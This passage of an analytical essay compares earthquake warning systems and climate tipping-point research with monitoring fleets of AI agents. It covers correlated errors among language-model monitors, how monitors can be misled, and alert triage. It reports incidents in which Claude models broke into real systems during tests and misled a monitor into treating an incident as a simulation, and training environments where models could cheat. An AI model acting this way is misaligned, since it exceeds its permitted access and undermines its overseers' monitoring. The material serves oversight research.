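A second algorithm, FinDer, uses the strength of the shaking and needs at least four neighbouring stations above a threshold. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in densely instrumented areas the first alert typically goes out four to six seconds after an earthquake starts. Early estimates can be far off, so for the first five seconds ShakeAlert alerts nobody more than 100 km away. In May 2023 its first estimate for an earthquake at Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, but this fell to 5.5 within those five seconds, so the delay prevented an unnecessary emergency alert in Sacramento.

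### Android phones as seismometers

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts applies the same principle to much worse sensors. A phone lying still can detect a P-wave with the accelerometer it normally uses to rotate its screen, and it then sends a signal and its approximate location to a server (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). Stogaitis told Dumé (2025, *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*) that the server looks for a source that would explain the times and strengths of the shaking at many phones. The server sends a "Be Aware" notice where it expects light shaking and a loud "Take Action" alert where it expects stronger shaking.

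By March 2024 the system had issued alerts for 1,279 events, and only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. That is a precision of 99.8%. Thunderstorms set off two of the false alerts, and an unrelated mass notification that made many phones vibrate set off the third.

Using many phones protects the system from unrelated bumps, but all three false alerts had a cause that moved many phones together. Thunder is especially hard to distinguish from an earthquake because it also spreads from one place, although it travels at the speed of sound, much slower than a P-wave. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* reports that the team later improved its modelling of acoustic events.

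Having many phones helped when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, off Marmara Ereğlisi in Türkiye, on 23 April 2025. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few hundred phones had triggered within 5.31 seconds, enough for a detection. Within 30 km of the epicentre, 560 phones triggered, while the national network had two stations. The phones detected the earthquake first because so many were on the coast. In a thinly populated area, they would probably have been slower than a good seismic network.

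The system alerted more than 16 million users. Mousavi and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, estimate that 90% of the people in the shaken area could have received a correct "Be Aware" notice in time, with a precision of 99%. The median warning was 56 seconds. But about 8 million people experienced stronger shaking. Only 1% of them could have received the "Take Action" alert, and it would have come 7 to 18 seconds after the stronger shaking arrived. The magnitude estimate had stopped at 6.04, so the area for the stronger alert was too small.

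An alert can also disturb the sensors that produced it. The system underestimated an aftershock about two minutes later and sent no alert for it. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, so fewer phones were still enough to measure shaking. Waves left over from the main earthquake also interfered.

The worst failure came in February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye began a sequence that killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the first earthquake but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. A magnitude 4.9 earthquake releases less than one 20,000th of the energy of a magnitude 7.8. Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025) reports that the system sent 469 "Take Action" alerts, when about 10 million people could have received one. About 500,000 people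 received the quieter notice. When Google's engineers later reran the event with revised algorithms, the system generated 10 million "Take Action" alerts.

The phones had correctly detected an earthquake. The fault was in the software that turned all their readings into a magnitude, so more phones would not necessarily have helped. Better sensors have a similar limit. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed seismometer recordings of the same earthquake through EPIC. EPIC produced an alert after 4.6 seconds, but its estimate peaked at magnitude 6.7 because it uses only about four seconds of data from each station, and this rupture kept growing.

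### The false alert in Nevada

At 8:07 on the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. It predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds later and light shaking in Reno after 12 seconds, according to its automatic summary, ShakeAlert (2025). Warnings went out through the government's wireless emergency system, the MyShake app and phone operating systems. Some reached San Francisco, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

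There was no earthquake, and USGS quickly cancelled the warning. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that the system had sent alerts too widely before, but that this was its first "through and through" false alert from a problem in the field.

ShakeAlert had nearly 1,700 stations of its own in the three states it serves and also drew on data from Nevada, according to a press report republished by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. Five stations near the border had appeared to agree. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary explanation:

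| Stations | Cause of the false reading |
|---|---|
| Three | Malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres |
| One | A broken seismometer |
| One | Local noise in a city |

City noise often triggers stations, but USGS says it is rarely strong enough to matter. Software safeguards against such signals "proved insufficient". California Governor Gavin Newsom linked the alert to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called the cause purely technical. The USGS explanation covers only the equipment and software, so it doesn't show whether staffing played a part.

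Counting five separate stations made the evidence look much stronger than it was. Suppose any one fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false trigger during the few seconds that matter. The probability of five independent faults coinciding is then $10^{-15}$. But if one communications fault accounts for three of the stations, only three faults have to coincide, and the probability is $10^{-9}$, which is still tiny but a million times larger.

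Both of ShakeAlert's seismic algorithms need at least four stations. If ShakeAlert had counted stations that share a source of error as one, including the three on the faulty link, the total would have been three and it would not have sent an alert. But with that rule, it might miss a real earthquake in a region where most stations share a link.

ShakeAlert has backups, but they guard against other problems. It processes data on servers in four cities, which protects it if one site fails but not if all four receive the same bad data. It also uses satellite positioning stations, which measure how far the ground has moved and send their data by a largely separate route. McGuire and colleagues note that this route worked normally during the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake in California, while the seismic data arrived late. But satellite data contributes only to estimates of magnitude 7 and above,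 and only after the seismometers have detected something, so it couldn't have prevented a false magnitude 5.9 detection.

Waiting would also have helped, because in a real earthquake more stations trigger as the waves spread. In Nevada the magnitude estimate began and ended at 5.9, and the final message still used only five stations. But if the earthquake had been real, waiting even a few seconds would have used up most of Carson City's warning.

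### How many independent nodes there are

The Nevada alert is an extreme case of a general problem, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size. This is the number of independent nodes that would carry as much information as a larger number of correlated ones. If $n$ readings each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

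Independent readings would give $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 10,000 nodes and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective sample size is about 99. Adding more nodes hardly helps, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$:

| Nodes | $\rho = 0.001$ | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 |
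| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 10.0 |

In the earlier example, 80 faulty agents in a fleet of 10,000 moved the fleet's average by 1.6 standard errors when scores were independent. At a correlation of 0.01, the standard error is ten times larger, so the same fault moves the average by only 0.16 standard errors, which is too little to detect.

Comparing the faulty server pool with the rest of the fleet still works. If the correlation comes from something that shifts every agent's score equally, such as a busy day, the operator removes that shift by subtracting one group's average from the other's. The pool still differs from the rest by about 18 standard errors.

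The formula measures whether errors rise and fall together, so it misses a constant error that every node shares. If every agent in the fleet always misreads the same clause of a contract, neither the variance nor $\rho$ will show it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

An operator who wants an independent check on a model might use a model from another company. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a separate leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

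Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A newer benchmark on a single subject, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found an even higher rate of agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

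Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective sample size to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

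Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But differences in item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this task, and the effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a larger panel of 32 models and still found about two effective votes by this measure.

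Some pairs of models may be much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a cluster of leading models whose deviations across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was 0.12. With only 62 tasks, the true correlation for that pair could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. A company's name is therefore a poor guide to independence, and operators should measure independence on their own cases.

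### Using several models as monitors

Suppose two monitors check every action an agent takes, and they miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the harmful ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that applies to the share that both miss:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is between the monitors' misses. Some worked values show how much it matters:

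| First monitor misses | Second monitor misses | $\rho$ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

In the last row, the monitor's greater independence doesn't make up for its extra mistakes, so a more independent monitor can still be a bad choice.

The two correlations come from experiments with 15 open models judging true and false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading this activity, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

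A monitor can also overrate agents that resemble it. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Judges also favoured models from other families that made mistakes similar to their own.

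Majority voting is therefore a weak way to combine several monitors. On the Colombian law questions, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which suggests sending a case to a person whenever any monitor objects. But if each of five monitors wrongly flags 5% of normal cases, reviewers could receive up to 25% of them.

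Choosing the panel more carefully helps somewhat. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each, swapping strong but redundant models for ones ranked 15th or lower in accuracy. The panels became slightly more accurate, and a broader measure of their diversity rose by 25% to 56%.

Operators can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers by asking two monitors about opposite claims, such as "the agent had permission for this refund" and "the agent did not have permission". If both monitors accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses cases where both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

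These experiments used short questions instead of long agent logs, so the exact correlations may not apply to a working monitor. An operator can measure the correlations between its own monitors by planting known faults and counting how often the monitors miss the same ones. A different kind of evidence, such as a payment system's records, is likely to add more than a third model, much as satellite positioning adds information that another seismometer can't.

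### A map of shared components

When agents share a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate stations. If 300 agents report that a supplier has gone bankrupt, they may all have misread the same web page in the same way. As evidence about the supplier, their reports should count as closer to one report than to 300.

But an operator who wants to know about the agents has the opposite interest, because a shared component is often the cause they are looking for. The faulty Argo salinity sensors shared a range of serial numbers, and the requests in the 2025 Claude routing fault shared a type of server. An operator could therefore build a map of components and use it as ShakeAlert uses geography:

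| Earthquake warning | AI fleet |
|---|---|
| A possible starting point | A component that may be at fault |
| A station's position | The model, prompt, tools, servers and vendors behind an agent |
| The time a wave reaches a station | The time a release reaches an agent |
| Nearby stations that stay quiet | Agents that have the component but behave normally |

Imagine that refund errors rise in three regions on the same day. A new tool had reached the regions at different times that day, while a new prompt had reached all of them at 09:00:

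| Region | Errors begin | Time since new tool | Time since new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:20 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B | 11:15 | 15 minutes | 135 minutes |
| C | 14:25 | 25 minutes | 325 minutes |

The operator can score each component much as EPIC scores a location, by summing the squared differences between each delay and the average delay. The tool scores 50 and the prompt 47,450, so the tool fits far better. If the agents in a fourth region had the tool but made no extra errors, that would count against the tool, as quiet stations count against a location. With only three regions and dozens of other changes that week, one of those changes might fit equally well by chance.

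**Release times are harder to use than wave arrivals.** Seismologists know roughly how fast a P-wave travels, but there is no standard delay between a software release and the errors it causes. For example, the Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The operator also has to know when the errors began, to within less than the gap between releases. If a monitor needs ten days of data to detect a small shift, the operator can't use it to tell which of two releases, two hours apart, caused the shift.

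Seismologists can't rerun an earthquake, but an operator can test a suspected tool by withdrawing it from half the agents in each region and seeing whether their errors stop. The operator can also plan releases so that their effects are easy to tell apart. If a new model and a new prompt always go out together, the map can't separate their effects, much as EPIC struggles to locate an earthquake when all its stations are on one side. Sending each change to a different random group of agents first would solve this.

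The map could also help operators avoid counting one incident twice. ShakeAlert used to match its two algorithms' results by location and time, and it sometimes treated one earthquake as two. It now compares the stations that contributed to each result. Similarly, an operator could treat two alerts as one incident if they come from mostly the same agents.

ShakeAlert itself could use a map of this kind, showing communications links. On an ordinary map, the five stations near the Nevada border looked like neighbours responding to the same earthquake, but three of them depended on the same connection.

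### What the map could not locate

**Hidden links between vendors** would not appear on the map. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator could list these models as separate components and still see both fail together. In their analysis, known features such as company and accuracy explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often pairs of models shared errors. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research that traces similar behaviour in different model families to shared training data, similar training methods and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

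Unannounced changes would also be missing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading models' failures on a fixed set of rule-based cases changed between months, although no new version had been announced. A fixed probe could roughly date such a change, but only if the probe was sensitive to it.

Some faults appear only when two particular components are used together. A prompt might fail with only one model, or a tool with only one prompt. The operator would then have to check combinations. Ten models, 50 prompts and 20 tools make 10,000 combinations, so a fleet of 10,000 agents would have, on average, one agent per combination, too few for averaging to show much.

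Shared faults can also come from information rather than components. A misleading web page can affect every agent that reads it, whatever model or prompt the agent uses, and agents can pass false information to one another. To trace these faults, an operator would need a record of which agents read which documents and exchanged which messages, and when. Those times might be more useful than release times for tracing a fault, because an agent can't repeat a false claim before receiving it, though it could make the same mistake independently.

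## Detecting slow drift and approaching regime shifts

A map of shared components helps most when errors have a clear starting time. Slow drift has no clear start, and a baseline updated daily can follow it so closely that the monitor never raises an alert.

### How a moving baseline hides drift

A common choice of baseline is an exponentially weighted average. Each day, the monitor moves the baseline $b$ a fixed fraction $w$ of the way towards the new reading $x$:

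$$b_t = b_{t-1} + w\,(x_t - b_{t-1})$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.05 and an agent's error score rises by 0.01 standard deviations a day. The departure is today's reading minus yesterday's baseline. It grows at first, because the baseline lags behind the score. But a larger departure also moves the baseline further, and once the baseline is rising by 0.01 a day, the departure stops growing. This happens when 0.05 times the departure equals 0.01, which makes the departure 0.2. Ignoring random variation, the figures are:

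| Day | Departure from a fixed baseline | Departure from the moving baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 365 | 3.65 | 0.20 |

With an alert level of 3, a monitor using the fixed baseline would raise an alert on day 300, and a cumulative-sum test would raise one much earlier. A monitor using the moving baseline would never raise an alert unless the score drifted 15 times faster.

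Resetting the baseline after every release hides slow drift. If each of 12 monthly releases makes the agents 0.3 standard deviations worse, no single change looks serious, but they are 3.6 standard deviations worse by the end of the year.

A fixed baseline eventually flags legitimate changes in the agents' work. An operator can use a moving baseline to detect sudden faults and a fixed one to detect drift. For the model itself, the first result from a fixed probe can serve as the fixed baseline, if the operator compares each new result with it and not just with last week's.

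### Fixed references in climate records

Climate scientists use fixed references for this reason, such as the WMO's 1850 to 1900 average. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), a study of Atlantic currents, cites projected warming of 0.27 to 0.36 °C per decade. At the lower rate, each year would be only about 0.15 °C warmer than the average of the previous ten, and that gap would not grow as the warming continued.

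A fixed reference is useful only if old and new measurements are comparable. Measurements of the sea surface were sparse before the mid-20th century, so researchers combine different instruments and fill the gaps with statistical estimates. Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, warn that these methods often prioritise getting the average right. In HadISST1, a widely used temperature record, the estimates tend towards the average where measurements are scarce. The early decades therefore look less variable than they were, and variability seems to rise as coverage improves. This matters because researchers use rising variability as a warning of regime shifts.

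### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they move to a different state. This is called critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review that covers fishery collapse, illustrates this with a ball in a well. As the sides of the well flatten, the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom after a push.

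A simple model shows what this does to the readings:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is the distance from equilibrium and $a$ is the share of it that remains one step later. The correlation between each reading and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is also $a$. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance $V$ of the readings settles where $V = a^2V + \sigma^2$, so

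$$V = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

As $a$ rises, both warning signs rise with it:

| $a$ | Share of a disturbance left after five steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26σ² |

Measuring this takes a lot of data. With 100 readings and a true $a$ of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so an operator couldn't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that the signs gave up to 250 years' warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

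The method also assumes that conditions change slowly enough for the system to stay close to equilibrium. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) notes that a random shock can also push a system into a new state while conditions stay the same. In that case there may be no slowing down beforehand. Even when slowing down occurs, it may not be useful. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing down gave beekeepers no actionable warning that a honey bee colony would collapse.

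### The dispute over the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict when a shift will happen from these signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Its collapse would cool northern Europe dramatically, according to *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025).

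Continuous direct measurements of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation began only in 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes*, a review of North Atlantic research, cites an estimate that detecting a decline would take 29 to 67 years of measurements, or until at least 2033. Because the direct record is so short, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, instead used sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic for 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove warming unrelated to the currents.

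They then calculated the variance and autocorrelation in 50-year windows and compared them with a fixed baseline from before 1924. Both had been above their normal range since about 1970. To estimate a date, they fitted the equation

$$dX = -\left(A(X-m)^2 + \lambda\right)dt + \sigma\,dB$$

where $X$ is the strength of the circulation, $A$ and $m$ are constants, and the last term is random noise. The pressure on the system is $\lambda$, which starts below zero and rises in a straight line from 1924. When it reaches zero, the stable state disappears. Extending the line gave a collapse around mid-century, with a 95% confidence interval of 2025 to 2095.

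Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain in the data archive *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024) that a coding error had moved the estimate by eight years. The corrected estimate is 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109. They say it holds only if the model is approximately correct. To support the model, they note that the equation fits a range of climate simulations surprisingly well, even far from the tipping point.

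Ben-Yami and colleagues object that the method assumes a tipping point and then estimates a date for it. They generated 10,000 series from a system that can't tip, with noise that became more correlated over time, and the method gave a tipping date for every one. When they applied it to other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, the estimates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700, and some runs gave no collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's own checks had already shown some of this sensitivity. Subtracting the global average change once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice moved the date from 2065 to 2123.

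The critics don't deny that the circulation may be losing stability. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider rising autocorrelation much less sensitive to these problems than a predicted date is, though they advise caution with variance.

### What researchers have published since

The strongest evidence against the predicted date came in April 2026. In *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) replaced the equation with a slightly more flexible one that allows a tipping point but doesn't require it. The new equation fitted the temperature record at least as well and predicted a smooth weakening with no collapse. They then applied the original method to data simulated from the new equation. The method mostly predicted a collapse around mid-century, but none occurred in the simulations.

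They also found that the confidence interval depended on a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had added to the calculation. Without it, the interval became 2042 to 2834. When Morr and colleagues corrected the averaging of the temperature data and removed areas covered by sea ice, the variance and autocorrelation no longer passed the original test for an unusual rise. This weakens both the predicted date and the evidence for a loss of stability, at least in that record.

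Others still expect an early collapse. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) applied machine learning to temperature and salinity data and predicted the transition before mid-century. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened at all. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, the UN's climate panel found no abrupt collapse this century in any of the latest generation of climate models, but the panel is less confident in this finding than it used to be.

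The statistical signs may also come too late to be useful. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated series that tipped with 50,000 that didn't, and the two groups were statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the tipping point.

Some researchers look for physical precursors instead. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward shift since 1993. A sign like this is easier to interpret than rising variance because it has a physical mechanism, but so far the evidence linking it to a collapse comes from a simulation.

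The objections to the date are convincing. The record alone can't establish a date, because another equation fits it equally well and gives none. It is still unclear whether the circulation is losing stability.

### Whether an AI fleet has an equilibrium

Most AI agents don't meet the conditions for this kind of warning. If an agent keeps no memory between cases, $a$ in the simple model is zero and stays there. When a vendor replaces an agent's model, behaviour changes in a single step with no slowing down in the earlier logs, so the vendor's release notice is a better warning than any statistic.

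Agents that have lasting memory or read one another's work may come closer to being a system that recovers from disturbances and is pushed slowly towards a shift. An error can persist in their notes until later work corrects it, which is a form of recovery. The push can also be slow, for example when outdated notes accumulate in a shared memory.

**Long conversations** provide some evidence about drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave models a writing task with strict rules, then over eight turns added instructions that increasingly conflicted with those rules. At each turn they measured how far the model's probabilities for its next words were from those of GPT-4.1, a fixed reference. This distance fluctuated around a stable level. In a separate test with simulated customers, reminding the models of their goal at two points lowered the average distance by 6%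 to 12%.

To test for recovery, Dongre and colleagues fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = \alpha + \beta D_t + \text{noise}$$

and found values of $\beta$ between −0.96 and −2.44. They interpret the negative values as a force that pulls the model back. But the share of a disturbance that carries over is $1 + \beta$, which is close to zero for several of the fits. Random readings around a fixed average, with no pull at all, would also give a $\beta$ of about −1. The most extreme fit implies a carry-over of −1.44, so each swing would be larger than the last, which contradicts a stable level. Eight turns are too few to estimate this well. The results do suggest that drift stayed limited in these short conversations, but they can't show how quickly a model recovers.

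*Agent Drift* (2026) reports more alarming results, with drift detectable after a median of 73 interactions and a decline that then accelerates. However, these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how deployed agents behave.

### Slowing down in a population of agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of critical slowing down. It simulates a small town where agents running on GPT-4o work in factories and must use up resources every day to survive. The agents can also message each other, share resources or attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values, such as benevolence or respect for tradition.

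In the stability tests, towns started with 3 to 33 agents, and half of the agents received the changed prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimated the stable population and the lower level at which a town tends to collapse. The gap between the two is the town's safety margin. They also measured the autocorrelation of the population in the towns that didn't collapse. The last column below uses the simple model to convert this autocorrelation into a recovery time.

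| Value removed | Safety margin (agents) | Lag-one autocorrelation | Days for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 46 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 99 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 63 |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 16 |

The theory predicts this order because towns with smaller margins recover more slowly. But the differences in autocorrelation are small, and some of the correlation may come from towns that were still growing towards their stable size. The town is also a deliberately harsh setting where agents die when they run out of resources, and few company fleets resemble it.

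More importantly, the experiment compares towns under fixed conditions. It shows that fragile towns have different statistics from robust ones, but it didn't test whether a monitor could raise an alert in time as a town was pushed slowly towards collapse. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with language-model agents.

Such an experiment looks feasible. In Zhang and colleagues' other tests, outcomes changed abruptly when about 25% of the agents had lost their benevolence. Researchers could raise that share slowly from zero in some towns and leave it unchanged in others, then count the correct warnings and the false alarms.

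An operator using the method on a real fleet would also have to rule out simpler explanations for a rise in variance. Suppose a company goes from scoring 100 randomly chosen cases a day to scoring 25. If random sampling causes most of the variation, the variance of the daily average roughly quadruples, as it would if $a$ rose from 0.5 to 0.9. But the autocorrelation wouldn't rise, so an operator who checked both statistics would catch the mistake.

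Oceanographers can't disturb the Atlantic to see how quickly it recovers, but operators can run this kind of test on a copy of their fleet. They can put a harmless false note into the test copy's shared memory and time how long the agents take to correct it. Repeating this every month with the same kind of note would measure recovery directly, without requiring decades of data.

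## From alert to response

Once a monitor raises an alert, a person or a program has to decide whether it is real and what to do about it. When harmful events are rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day and ten of those sessions are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. It then catches 9.9 harmful sessions on average, but it also flags about 10,000 normal ones, so only 0.1% of its alerts are correct. In general,

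$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $s$ is the share of harmful sessions the monitor catches and $f$ is the share of normal sessions it flags. When $\pi$ is this small, almost everything depends on $f$. Raising $s$ from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a session a day. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision about tenfold, to 1%.

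A cheaper way to raise precision is to send every flagged session to another monitor. If each monitor is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the figures are:

| Monitors in sequence | Harmful sessions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

If the monitors tended to make mistakes on the same sessions, and the second flagged 30% of the normal sessions that the first had wrongly flagged, 3,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be only 0.3%.

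The company can also monitor only the sessions where harm is likely. Suppose that in 10,000 of the million sessions, the agents could make payments or submit forms, and that eight of the ten harmful sessions are among them. A single monitor on those 10,000 would raise about 108 alerts, 7.3% of them correct. That is nearly as precise as running two monitors on all million sessions, but the company would never check the other two harmful sessions.

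### How many alerts a person can handle

Industrial control rooms have dealt with this problem for decades. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, sets benchmarks for the average number of alarms per operator in normal running:

| Average rate | Assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
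| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The guide considers up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset manageable and more than 100 excessive. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales.

One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. At that rate, the company with a million sessions would need about 70 people on duty around the clock to handle the alerts from one monitor. With two monitors in sequence, it would need one person. But a control-room operator can often judge an alarm from a few dials, while a long agent log takes much longer to review. At half an hour per log, each position could handle 48 alerts a day, and the company would need three people on duty even with the second monitor.

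Reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company checks its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. Automated monitors flagged environments in which a model could cheat, and people decided how to respond to each flag. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether the workload caused those mistakes. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

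### A search of 481 million transcripts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found these incidents and what it had missed.

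Staff had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, they relied on an AI agent's search, which missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. They found that set in August while gathering material for METR, the outside organisation investigating the incidents. It contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That incident happened in January, so it went undetected for about seven months.

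Anthropic then searched much more widely, in two stages:

| Stage | Transcripts examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | about 481 million | 9.2 million flagged |
| Claude reviews the flagged transcripts | 9.2 million | The four known incidents found again, and none as bad or worse |

The four incidents consisted of seven runs, so the reviewing model had to find seven transcripts among 9.2 million. At a minute per transcript, a person working eight hours a day would need more than 50 years to read them all. A minute would also be far too short, because each of the seven contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

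**The result is reassuring, but it's weaker than it looks.** The transcripts came from testing and training, not from customers, so they can't show how often such incidents occur in ordinary use. Finding all four known incidents is also little evidence of how many others the search might miss. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

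An operator could measure the miss rate better by planting altered transcripts. If it planted 200 and the search found 190, the true detection rate for similar incidents would probably be within about three percentage points of 95%.

The reviewing model could also be misled. In a test, the attacking model's reasoning led a newer Anthropic monitor to treat the worst of the incidents as a simulation.

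### The false police tip

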